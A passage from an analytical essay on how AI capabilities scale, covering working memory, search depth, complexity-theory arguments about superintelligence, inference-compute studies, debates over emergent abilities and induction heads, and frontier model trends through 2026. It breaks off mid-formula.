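A language model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Some windows hold hundreds of thousands of words, while the human span is about seven items. A long window is more like a desk covered with papers than a large working memory. The person sitting there can reach every page but may be unable to combine five facts from five pages in a single thought.

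The usual design of these models explains the difference. A model produces text in small pieces, and before each piece it processes the text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can combine information from elsewhere in the window and pass on the result. A longer window therefore doesn't increase the number of combining steps before each piece.

Suppose a text contains these statements, in order, and asks for the final value of *A*:

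*A* = 4, *B* = *A* + 3, *C* = 2 × *B*, *A* = *C* − 1

The model has to carry out each step and ignore the old value of *A*, which is still in the window and could be mistaken for the current one. If it writes down that *B* is 7, *C* is 14 and *A* is now 13, each line takes only one step, and the model can read the earlier results from the text. The animal with room for two items could use the same method to decide whether to flee.

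Cantlon and Piantadosi think the history of AI supports their theory, because general methods with more computing power overtook hand-built rules in chess, speech recognition and vision. They also note that some models do well at certain tasks only when they have billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A later section examines whether such gains are sudden. But a model with more parameters can store more knowledge as well as combine more items, so better performance in larger models is not direct evidence about working memory.

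A larger working memory may not help early in learning. Read cites a 1993 experiment in which neural networks learned to process complex sentences only if they began with a small working memory that gradually grew. He adds that the evidence for a similar effect in children is mixed.

Psychologists' tests also need changes before they can measure the same thing in a model. In the *n-back* test, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the one *n* places earlier. The person has to remember the earlier letters, but a model usually still has them in its context window and only has to find the right position. The model may also misapply the instructions and compare each letter with the one just before it when it should go back three. A tester could then mistake its low score for a sign of limited working memory, unless they also checked its answers against the key for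 the one-back test.

A better test would keep the length of the text fixed and vary how many values the model has to track, or how often they change. If the model can hold only a fixed number of values, its accuracy should stay high up to that number and then fall sharply. If it instead has a small chance of error at each update, the errors should build up steadily, as they do in any task with many steps.

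A larger model that did much better on a long test might therefore have more working memory, or it might just make fewer mistakes. To find out which, the tester would have to vary the number of values and the number of updates separately, and compare answers with and without written working.

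## Search costs: when more thinking buys less, and when it buys more

Even a mind with plenty of working memory can examine only so many possibilities. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, and the opponent has about 35 replies to each, so looking two moves ahead already means examining more than a thousand positions. (A move here is one turn by one player.) With *b* options at each step, looking *d* steps ahead means examining about *b*ᵈ positions. Programmers call *b* the branching factor. A budget of *N* positions therefore reaches a depth of

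*d* = ln *N* / ln *b*

| Positions examined | Depth at *b* = 35 | Depth at *b* = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.9 moves | 7.7 moves |
| 1 billion | 5.8 moves | 11.6 moves |
| 1 trillion | 7.8 moves | 15.4 moves |

Search depth grows smoothly with computation, but each thousandfold increase adds only the same amount, about two moves at *b* = 35.

A better rule is to discard an option as soon as it proves worse than one already found. Suppose a chess program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that a second move lets its opponent win its queen. It can drop the second move without looking at the other replies, and this will never change its final choice. If it also happens to look at the best moves first, it needs to examine only about the square root of the full number of positions, which is like cutting *b* from 35 to 6. The same computer can then search twice as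 deep. Searching that deep at *b* = 35 would require examining about 700 million times as many positions.

This is probably the clearest way for a search to produce a jump. But programs that guess the best move less reliably still get part of the saving, so the improvement can also come in stages.

Each further cut in the number of options helps more than the last. With a billion positions to examine, going from 35 options per move to 34 lets a program look a twentieth of a move further ahead, while going from three to two lets it look eleven moves further. A player whose judgment improved steadily would therefore see further ahead at an increasing rate. But a program that cuts this hard may throw away the best move, and one that follows a single option at each step is only guessing.

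### The argument from complexity

Some critics infer from computing demands like these that a superhuman AI would not be very powerful. They draw on computational complexity theory, which studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The writer Ramez Naam argues that designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. If the difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could, with the same effort, design a mind only 1.4 times as intelligent as the team, or 70 percent as intelligent as itself. Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, points out that some mathematical problems will always be hard for computers. *“Intelligence” is not a technical term. Hardness is* (Adams, 2026), a post on an investment firm's website, also argues that complexity is a sounder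 guide to what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, disputes nearly every step of the argument that computational complexity limits AI. According to the argument, most tasks that matter are computationally hard, so nobody can solve large versions of them, and the best thinker can solve only slightly larger versions than others can. These slightly better solutions would bring slightly larger rewards, which would make little difference in the long run.

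He objects to Naam's figure because an AI could copy itself and get a mind 100 percent as intelligent. The figure also depends on the AI starting from nothing. If the AI builds on the work already done, Naam's square law is the square-root case in the earlier table on self-improvement, and progress is steady rather than declining. Only a much steeper rise in difficulty, such as an exponential one, would slow progress sharply.

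### What Gwern's reply establishes

Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern finding the exact best answer in the worst case, which people rarely need. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The number of possible routes grows very quickly as cities are added, yet by 2007 researchers had a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible. Approximation doesn't work for every hard problem, since a password that is 99 percent right still fails. In a LessWrong discussion of *Complexity No Bar to AI*, a reader replied that complexity is still "a decent heuristic", especially when it measures the average difficulty of getting an approximate answer.

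Protein folding, one of Naam's examples, supports both sides. Finding the best fold for an arbitrary chain is a hard problem in theory, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has predicted the shapes of about 200 million proteins. Natural proteins are easier than the worst case because they have to fold by themselves in a living cell.

Gwern also notes that people can change a problem to suit the machine. A warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way can follow lines painted on the floor. Such changes are common, but it is conjecture that similar ones exist for the problems that would matter most to an AI, such as designing a better AI.

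Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, such as a computer's speed, and how much these matter depends on the problem. If the work grows with the square of a problem's size, a machine a thousand times faster can handle a problem about 32 times larger. In the chess search with 35 options per move, the same machine can look only about two moves further ahead. Gwern is right that speed can separate two thinkers who face the same theoretical limits, but on problems like the chess search, speed alone won't separate them by much.

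Gwern's last point is that small advantages can decide contests. In 2016 the best chess program, Komodo, had a rating of 3,358, and the world champion Magnus Carlsen's peak was 2,882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 percent per game. If we ignore draws, it would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches. The arithmetic is sound, but a lead of 476 points is large. A player who wins 55 percent of games would win only 59 percent of five-game matches, and 84 percent of matches over 101 games. A small edge becomes decisive only over many rounds that all depend on the same skill. Gwern expects business and politics to work this way, which is plausible in places, but he doesn't demonstrate it.

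Gwern also accepts that returns to brain size fall, whereas Yudkowsky thinks they didn't fall steeply in hominins. A cat has about eleven times as many neurons as a mouse and doesn't seem eleven times as good at catching mice. But Gwern replies that humans remade the planet anyway. The cognitive return can fall while the practical return stays high, and the argument from complexity concerns only the cognitive return.

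### Playing strength and computation

Board games allow a direct test of how much extra computation helps, because researchers can vary the computation and count the wins. They usually measure strength in Elo points, the scale used for the Komodo and Carlsen ratings. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in favor of the stronger player.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points, a measure of playing strength. Jones looked for sudden jumps in performance that might mark an insight and found none, though he cautioned that this might be peculiar to Hex. Each network eventually stopped improving, so the steady gains came from using larger networks as computation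 increased.

Perfect play needed seven times as much computation for each increase in board size. This growth is exponential, but far slower than the growth in possible positions. Each cell is empty, black or white, so going from an 8×8 to a 9×9 board multiplies the number of arrangements by more than a hundred million. The networks had evidently learned rules that let them ignore nearly all of these arrangements.

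Jones's most cited result concerns the exchange between training and search. Ten times more training allowed a network to play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until there was no search left to remove. Training improves a network's judgment about which moves deserve attention, so this is roughly the price of a better discarding rule. For language models, MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model with a tenth of the training needs about 25 times more computation per answer to keep up. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.)

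*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites similar results for Connect Four and Pentago. Braun trained a small chess network and tested it with different amounts of search in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026).

| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

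The curve is smooth and flattens steadily. Some of the flattening may come from the game itself, because strong players draw more often. Of the 100 games used to calculate each rating, 18 were draws at 100 searches per move and 56 at 100,000. The larger searches also explored several lines at once, which makes each search a little less useful.

Braun also trained a network with about a thirteenth as many parameters to imitate the first. With 100,000 searches per move it reached 2,873, slightly below what the larger network reached with 1,000. Each search takes more compute in the larger network, but probably not a hundred times more, so the larger network's better judgment let it play slightly better with less compute per move.

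Progress can stay steady even when returns to computation fall. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) studied chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, and attributed at least half of the improvement in each to computing power. The computing power used in these fields had grown by 38 to 145 percent a year since 1990, depending on the field, which amounts to a tenfold increase every three to seven years. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain, gains will arrive at regular intervals until the growth in computing power slows.

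### Computation per answer

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Its closest equivalent to thinking time is the length of this working, which researchers count in tokens (words or pieces of words).

*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of computation and then levels off, early on school mathematics and much later on competition problems. Sometimes accuracy falls with more computation. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models on 60 competition problems and found that accuracy peaked at around 12,000 tokens, though with so few problems, a handful of different answers could move the peak.

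Longer thinking helps least when the model lacks a fact, because reasoning can't supply a date the model never learned. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its higher settings, but its accuracy on factual questions barely changed.

The widest comparison comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the inference budgets of leading models well beyond the usual limits. Some budgets rose far more than others, and the last column below adjusts for this.

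| Test | Budget in tokens | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 points | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 points | 9.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 points | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 points | 1.0 |
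| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 |

The mathematics result rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Still, a tenfold increase in thinking can improve results greatly or not at all, depending on the task.

Feedback explains part of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, trying again added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when it wasn't. Some of the extra gain may come from lucky guesses, since models could submit up to 999 answers. But a search needs some way to recognise a good result. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that AISI concluded extra computation helps most where a system can check its own work, for example by running a program.

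### Smooth totals from abrupt tasks

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget on computer-security tasks raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising budgets from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no levelling off observed.

On any single task, by contrast, a model's success follows an S-shaped curve, as Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports the same shape as the limit on how much a model can write is raised. Accuracy is close to zero until the limit approaches the length a solution needs, and then it rises sharply.

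A model's success on each task can rise steeply at a particular token budget, while its total score across many tasks rises steadily. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and the budgets they need are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between a thousand and ten million tokens. Each tenfold increase in the budget then solves 25 more tasks. If half of the tasks instead needed about a million tokens, the total would leap at that point, even with the same model. How smoothly the total rises therefore depends partly on which tasks the testers chose.

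It is also unclear whether the example shows diminishing returns. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that longer jobs take more work for anyone. A person who spends ten hours on a ten-hour job is no less efficient than one who spends an hour on a one-hour job. If the tasks that need ten times as many tokens are also ten times as long, a straight line on a logarithmic chart shows no loss of efficiency. The Decoder reports that across 289 software and security tasks, the tokens a system needs follow a power law in the time a human expert needs. Returns fall with task length only if the exponent is above 1, meaning that a job twice as long takes more than twice as many tokens.

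Using a better model helps more than giving an older one a bigger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved tasks that older ones had not solved even with large budgets, and were more reliable. The newer models used fewer tokens on some tests but not on others. Jorgensen and colleagues add that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve. Overall capability may be predictable even if the particular abilities that make it up are not. Yudkowsky made a similar point to Christiano.

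### Getting stuck

Blind repetition is a simple standard for judging whether long thinking is worthwhile. Suppose one program makes *n* independent attempts at a task and another makes *m*. The best attempt is equally likely to be any of them, so the first program wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). If it makes ten times as many attempts, its odds are ten to one, which is a lead of 400 Elo points. Blind repetition gains the same 400 points for every tenfold increase in effort, whatever the task. Jones noticed that his Hex players did about this well. A program that learns from its earlier attempts should do better.

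*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) applied this standard to four AI agents, systems that work through a task over many steps. On fourteen open-ended problems, several agents initially gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. By the largest budgets, around 100 million tokens, all four were gaining fewer than 400. They were still improving, but starting afresh would have worked better. On one packing puzzle, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points and ten short ones by 355.

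In seven programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days, the best human contestants showed the opposite pattern, with each doubling of their time bringing a larger gain than the last. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that people keep learning about a problem as they work on it. That seems likely, but they studied only contestants who finished near the top, and selecting by final results favours people who improved late.

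The proposed explanation for the agents' slowdown is that an agent settles on an approach early and then only refines it. In a simple mathematical model where a session can never leave its first approach, a session with ten times the budget eventually has only even odds of beating a shorter one, because the luck of the first choice outweighs everything that comes later.

### Evolution as a search

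Natural selection can also get stuck, because it has no foresight. Suppose a better brain requires ten changes, and each trial has a one in a hundred chance of producing the next one. If each change helps by itself, selection can keep them one at a time, and the search takes about 1,000 trials. If the changes help only in combination, all ten must appear at once, which would take about 10²⁰ trials.

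Now suppose that two of the changes are useless unless they occur together, and that the other eight help only once that pair is in place. The pair takes about 10,000 trials and the other eight take about 800. Nothing improves for the first 93 percent of the trials, and then nine improvements come in quick succession. The length of the wait depends on how hard a step is to find, not on how much ability it adds, so the pair might add no more than any of the eight changes that followed.

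The long wait before humans appeared is therefore consistent with either a modest or a large final step. A single idea can have a large effect, as the chess programmers' discarding rule did when it doubled the depth of search. To learn how large a step was, we would have to compare minds with and without it, and for our ancestors the nearest substitutes are tests on living apes.

*Computation complexity of AGI design* takes the search argument much further, suggesting that designing a general intelligence from scratch may be intractable and that evolution succeeded through the kind of planetary luck discussed earlier. To fit this with the timing of human evolution, the essay supposes that human intelligence combines two modules, one of them easy to find. Evolution might then have found the easy one in the last few million years.

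Even if that is right about evolution, engineers search differently. The usual way to train a neural network is to calculate, for every connection, which direction of change would reduce the network's errors, and then adjust all the connections together. Natural selection depends on useful mutations arising by chance, so the time evolution took to produce a human mind is a poor guide to how long engineers will need.

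## Sudden abilities in language models: real changes or effects of measurement

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Developers measure its predictions with the *loss*, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gives the right token a 50 percent chance, its loss on that token is 0.69, which drops to 0.11 at 90 percent. As developers use more computation for training, the loss falls along a smooth curve, which researchers have followed over more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on some tasks, however, stay near the level of guessing over a wide range of model sizes and then climb steeply.

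Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of these cases. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extending the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it. One of their tests combined three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² training operations, when scores rose well above zero. Google's LaMDA models needed about five times as much computation before their scores rose.

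In another test, models had to judge the meaning of a word in context. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that the design or the training method was at fault. Google later beat chance with a model of 540 billion parameters, without making the design change that GPT-3's developers had suggested. So a method may not have reached its limit even if scores stay flat over a wide range of model sizes.

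### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If the loss falls smoothly, the chance *p* of getting a single token right rises smoothly. But a test that requires all *n* tokens to be right measures roughly *p*ⁿ, which stays near zero until *p* is high and then rises steeply, as in the ten-step task described earlier.

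We can try this on three-digit addition, using scores that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) cite in *Large Language Models and Emergence*. For the last column, we assume that every answer has three digits and that errors in different digits are independent.

| Parameters | Whole answer right | Implied chance per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

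*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported a significant jump in arithmetic between its two largest models, the larger of which was 13 times the size of the other. The gain in the score for whole answers rises from about 6 points per doubling of model size to about 19, but the gain in the implied score per digit falls from about 19 points per doubling to 13. There was also no model between the two largest sizes to show how the scores rose from one to the other.

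Schaeffer and colleagues ran a direct test on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When only a perfect answer counted, scores rose abruptly with size. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct the same answers, the models improved steadily with size. They then asked many more questions and found that even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance. A short test easily misses this, because a model that is right once in a thousand tries will score zero on a 100-question test about 90 percent of the time.

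Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed on it appeared under just two scoring rules. One gave credit only for a perfect answer. The other gave full credit if the model put the most probability on the correct option, and none otherwise. With two options, a model that moves from 49 to 51 percent on the right one goes from no credit to full credit. When they rescored LaMDA's answers by the squared difference between its probabilities and the correct answers, the jumps disappeared.

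This explains the arithmetic results well, but the jumps still matter. A sum with one wrong digit is of little use, so the models became useful for arithmetic suddenly even though their ability rose gradually.

The measurement explanation doesn't cover every case. Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities, and Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored models on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and C-Eval, using continuous measures, including the squared-gap rule. Performance still began to improve only after the loss fell below a certain level.

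Some tasks may also need a minimum number of layers. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem for which this minimum depends on the problem's difficulty, and presents this as a strong counterargument to Schaeffer and colleagues. It shows that the full ability can have a sharp boundary. But a network that is one layer short might still get some answers right by a cruder method, so a score that gives partial credit could rise before the network has enough layers.

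### How a circuit can form abruptly

Wei and Schaeffer compared finished models of different sizes. A single model can also change suddenly during training, and researchers understand much of the mechanism in one such case.

Language models contain *attention heads*, components that give each token access to information from earlier tokens. Two heads in different layers can combine into a circuit that copies patterns. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the text reaches "Mrs" again, the circuit helps the model predict "Dursley".

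1. The head in the earlier layer has attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" carries the label "came after Mrs".
2. The head in the later layer searches for a token with that label and finds "Dursley".
3. It raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

The second head is called an *induction head*. The method works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never appeared in training. It can't work in an ordinary one-layer network, because the second head depends on the first head's output.

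Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training. To see how much the models gained from extra context, they measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to about 0.4 and stayed there. This means that the extra context at first multiplied the probability of the right token by less than 1.2, and afterward by about 1.5.

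Induction heads formed in the same window of training. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", where they now gave a higher probability to another "Dursley".

Two experiments support a causal link. When the researchers changed the design so that the copying circuit needed only one layer, one-layer models gained the ability too, and deeper models gained it earlier. When they removed the induction heads from small models built only from attention heads, the models lost almost all of the benefit of extra context. The evidence for large models is only correlational, and in some cases it comes from 15 snapshots of training.

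The change shows up in the loss itself, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have produced it. It is also the closest match in language models to the last gear in Yudkowsky's machine, since one small mechanism improved predictions across many kinds of text. But the jump happened during training rather than as models got larger. Every model with at least two layers went through it, and larger models ended up with about the same benefit as smaller ones.

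The circuit probably forms abruptly because its parts are of little use separately. Suppose the benefit of a circuit is the product of the strengths of its parts, and each part starts at 1 percent of full strength. Training strengthens a part at a rate that depends on how much improving it would raise the benefit, which is proportional to the product of the other parts' strengths. While all the parts are weak, that product is tiny, so each part improves very slowly at first.

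| Parts that must work together | Benefit after 50% of the time | After 90% | After 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 90% | 99% |
| 2 | 1% | 40% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.08% | 13% |

This is a simplified model, but it resembles what researchers have found. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the sudden change. The timing of an abrupt change can also be predictable. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simplified network, the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length makes the head take four times as long to form.

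A different kind of sudden change occurs in small networks that learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes how such a network first memorises its training examples but does no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, it suddenly gets the new ones right as well. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

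The timing of the sudden improvement depends partly on a penalty for large connection strengths, which can favor a general rule over memorized answers. According to Hong and Hong, the circuits for the rule build up gradually while the score on new examples stays flat. Someone who looked only at that score would therefore have no warning of the improvement.

### Models of the same size that split into two groups

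Training begins with random connection strengths, and researchers usually train only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when they train hundreds. In one experiment, they trained 200 small networks of each size that differed only in their random start. They taught the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

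At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed. As the networks grew, the share that succeeded and the average score of the successful ones both rose gradually. The most common score jumped because at some size the successful group became the larger one. On a related counting task, scores changed smoothly with size for some random starts and jumped sharply for others.

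A simple example shows how this can mislead. Suppose models come in five sizes, and each size has the chance shown below of learning a task. Models that learn the task always succeed at it, and the rest always fail. Many laboratories each train one model of each size.

| Model size | Chance of learning the task | Laboratories whose first success comes at this size |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 10% |
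| Second | 30% | 27% |
| Third | 50% | 32% |
| Fourth | 70% | 22% |
| Largest | 90% | 9% |

The average score across all laboratories rises steadily, by 20 points with each increase in model size. But each laboratory sees only scores of 0 or 100 percent, and they disagree about where the threshold is. About 41 percent of them also see a model fail at a task that a smaller one has mastered. Each laboratory's results are correct for its own models, but they don't show that the ability appears at a fixed size.

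Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous score, the highest loss on any single token of the answer, and the two groups remained, so this part of the effect isn't due to scoring. They also found a real threshold: networks with fewer than three layers never learned to add longer numbers, and a successful group appeared as soon as networks had three. But most networks succeeded only at larger sizes, so a researcher who trained one model per size would have put the minimum too high.

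Their test on a practical language model is less convincing. Training large models hundreds of times costs too much, so they took existing Qwen2.5 models, randomised only the last layers in 80 separate runs, and trained the models further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 percent of the mixture, runs of the model with half a billion parameters split into two groups, one scoring near zero and the other 25 percent or higher. The model with 1.5 billion parameters always scored about 25 percent or more. Guessing gives 25 percent on a question with four options, so the groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, a much smaller change than learning the answers.

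Scores split more clearly in small networks trained from scratch to turn statements into questions. The training examples fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. Networks with three layers mostly scored around 70 percent on sentences where the two rules give different questions. Networks with six layers followed one rule more consistently, so most scored 100 percent, but some had learned the word-order rule and scored zero.

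Human evolution is more like one training run than an average over hundreds. Even if the chance of a lineage gaining some key ability rose gradually with brain size, the one lineage that gained it might still show a jump. The split between networks shows that a single history can contain a real jump while the underlying odds rise smoothly, but it isn't evidence that this happened in human evolution.

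### Learning where to look

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same randomness in Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published many snapshots of each training run. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts each, and set four tasks:

- repeating a string of numbers that appeared earlier in the text
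- completing a word that had occurred before
- continuing a numbered list
- naming the right person at the end of a sentence about John and Mary

A model passed if it gave the correct next token more probability than any other.

All ten models with 160 million parameters passed the number task, as did all ten with 410 million. At smaller sizes, some training runs succeeded and others never did. Even small models learned to complete a repeated word early in training, but most models of around 124 million parameters often failed the John and Mary task. Across the tasks, larger models succeeded more often and earlier in training, though models of the same size learned the same task at widely different times.

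Ten successes out of ten do not show that every start would succeed. If one start in four failed, ten successes in a row would happen about 6 percent of the time. The researchers also used a single example for each task. When they tried several number strings, only seven of the 410-million-parameter models solved them all.

The probability of the right answer stayed very low for most of the wait, then jumped between two neighbouring snapshots, usually 1,000 training steps apart in a run of 143,000. Baherwani and colleagues traced the jump to attention heads that had learned which words to attend to. In the John and Mary sentence, for instance, one head at first put much of its attention weight on "John", then moved most of it to "Mary".

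To test whether this caused the improvement, the researchers took the snapshot from just before the jump and gave some of its attention heads the attention patterns they had just after it. Changing up to 16 heads, and nothing else in the model, recovered most of the gain. This is good evidence that the earlier model already had most of the other machinery it needed. One weakness is that they chose the heads that helped most on the same example they used to measure the effect. On average, only about a quarter of the most important heads were shared between different number strings, though this is much more than chance would predict.

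An artificial task shows why this kind of pattern can be hard to find. The network was given 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more. Each new bit was 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits were 1. A network that has found two of the three bits still can't do better than chance, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. It therefore has no partial success to build on, as in the earlier example of evolution as a search, where some changes help only in combination. The loss stayed flat for long periods and fell steeply each time the network found another set of bits. When the researchers pushed the network's attention toward the right places, it learned smoothly and almost at once.

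Tasks were also harder when the relevant inputs could be in more places. With 32 input bits, networks trained for 10,000 steps almost never learned the task unless the answer depended on a single bit or on all of them. In another task, where the rule used only neighbouring cells, lengthening the input turned steady learning into a long wait followed by a drop. More attention heads helped in both tasks, possibly because each head searches separately. This might partly explain why larger models learn such patterns sooner.

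Thousands of such steps at different times could add up to a smooth loss curve, just as steep curves on single tasks added up to smooth totals in the section on search costs. Baherwani and colleagues favor this view, but they tested only elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters. They leave open whether writing a working program or planning a research project depends on attention patterns in the same way. If a complex ability needs many such patterns, it could improve gradually as they form, or appear only after the last one has formed.

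### Whether a jump is emergence

Krakauer and colleagues object to calling these sudden abilities "emergent". In complexity science, they argue, a property is emergent when it allows a new and much shorter description of a system. For example, an engineer can use water's pressure and total mass to predict how it flows, without tracking any molecule. A property can meet this definition without appearing suddenly, and a sudden rise in a test score doesn't show that such a description exists.

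They list five conditions, of which at least some should hold before anyone speaks of emergence:

- *Scaling:* adding more components produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
- *Criticality:* the system changes rapidly into a new organisation, as when water freezes.
- *Compression:* the system uses shorter internal representations to work more accurately or cheaply.
- *Novel bases:* the system finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities.
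- *Generalisation:* abilities gained on one task help with others.

Most claims about language models don't meet this standard, because they rest on scores alone and nobody has shown what changed inside the model. Krakauer and colleagues are also wary because developers train these models to perform well, whereas nobody designs a crystal's properties into its atoms. They would use the term only when researchers can identify both an ability and the new internal representation behind it.

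Induction heads seem to come fairly close to meeting this standard. They appear during a rapid reorganisation, work on tokens of every kind, and can be described in one sentence even though thousands of connection strengths implement them. The arithmetic scores in Wei's collection fall far short because they measure only the models' answers. Havlík (2025) takes the opposite side in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that neural networks are complex systems whose overall behaviour nobody can derive from their individual neurons. By this looser standard, nearly everything a large network does would be emergent.

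Resolving the dispute over the word wouldn't settle how worried or hopeful anyone should be about jumps. An ability can meet none of the five conditions and still surprise its developers, or meet several and arrive slowly enough for everyone to expect it.

### What developers can predict before training

Developers can predict a planned model's loss quite well by extending the curve from smaller models. They can often predict its average score on a known task too, if they use enough questions to detect rare successes and give credit for partly correct answers. If small models don't yet show an ability, developers can train one specifically on the task, which can give an early sign of what a larger model will do without that training. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Snell and others in which such training made some abilities appear in smaller models than usual.

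It is much harder to predict whether a particular model will have a particular skill. Havlík cites an experiment in which changing a single starting connection strength by about one part in ten billion altered the finished network as much as randomising all the starting strengths. If 70 percent of starts would lead to success, the best available forecast is a 70 percent chance, and a company that can afford only one large run will either succeed or fail. The loss doesn't help much with this prediction. In Zhao's experiment with the Qwen models, the training losses of the 80 versions formed a single smooth cluster, while their exam results split into groups.

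Training hundreds of small models could show how the odds of learning a skill change with model size. But the trend might not hold for a much larger model, especially if the skill needs a minimum number of layers that none of the small models had.

All of these methods also require someone to think of the task first. Wei and colleagues noted that people probably don't know everything a language model can do when given a few examples, because its developers didn't explicitly train it on those tasks. This supports part of Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano, that a smooth trend is of limited use to people who don't know which ability to plot. Once people do know, however, they can often measure a weaker version of the ability that already existed, which gives Christiano some support.

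## Frontier systems from 2023 to 2026: steady overall trends and abrupt results on single tests

Between March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, the best available model changed every few months. Outside groups tested most of these models. Scores on the groups' broad measures rose fairly steadily, with one clear change of pace in 2024, but scores on some single tests went from almost zero to well over half within months.

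### One score from many tests

A test of AI is usually informative for only a year or two, because at first every model fails it and before long every new model passes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, addresses this by combining many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The method resembles one that exam boards use. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) sets it out for a mathematics index built on the same principle. Each model has an ability *θ*, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a sharpness *a*. If *p* is the chance that the model answers correctly, then

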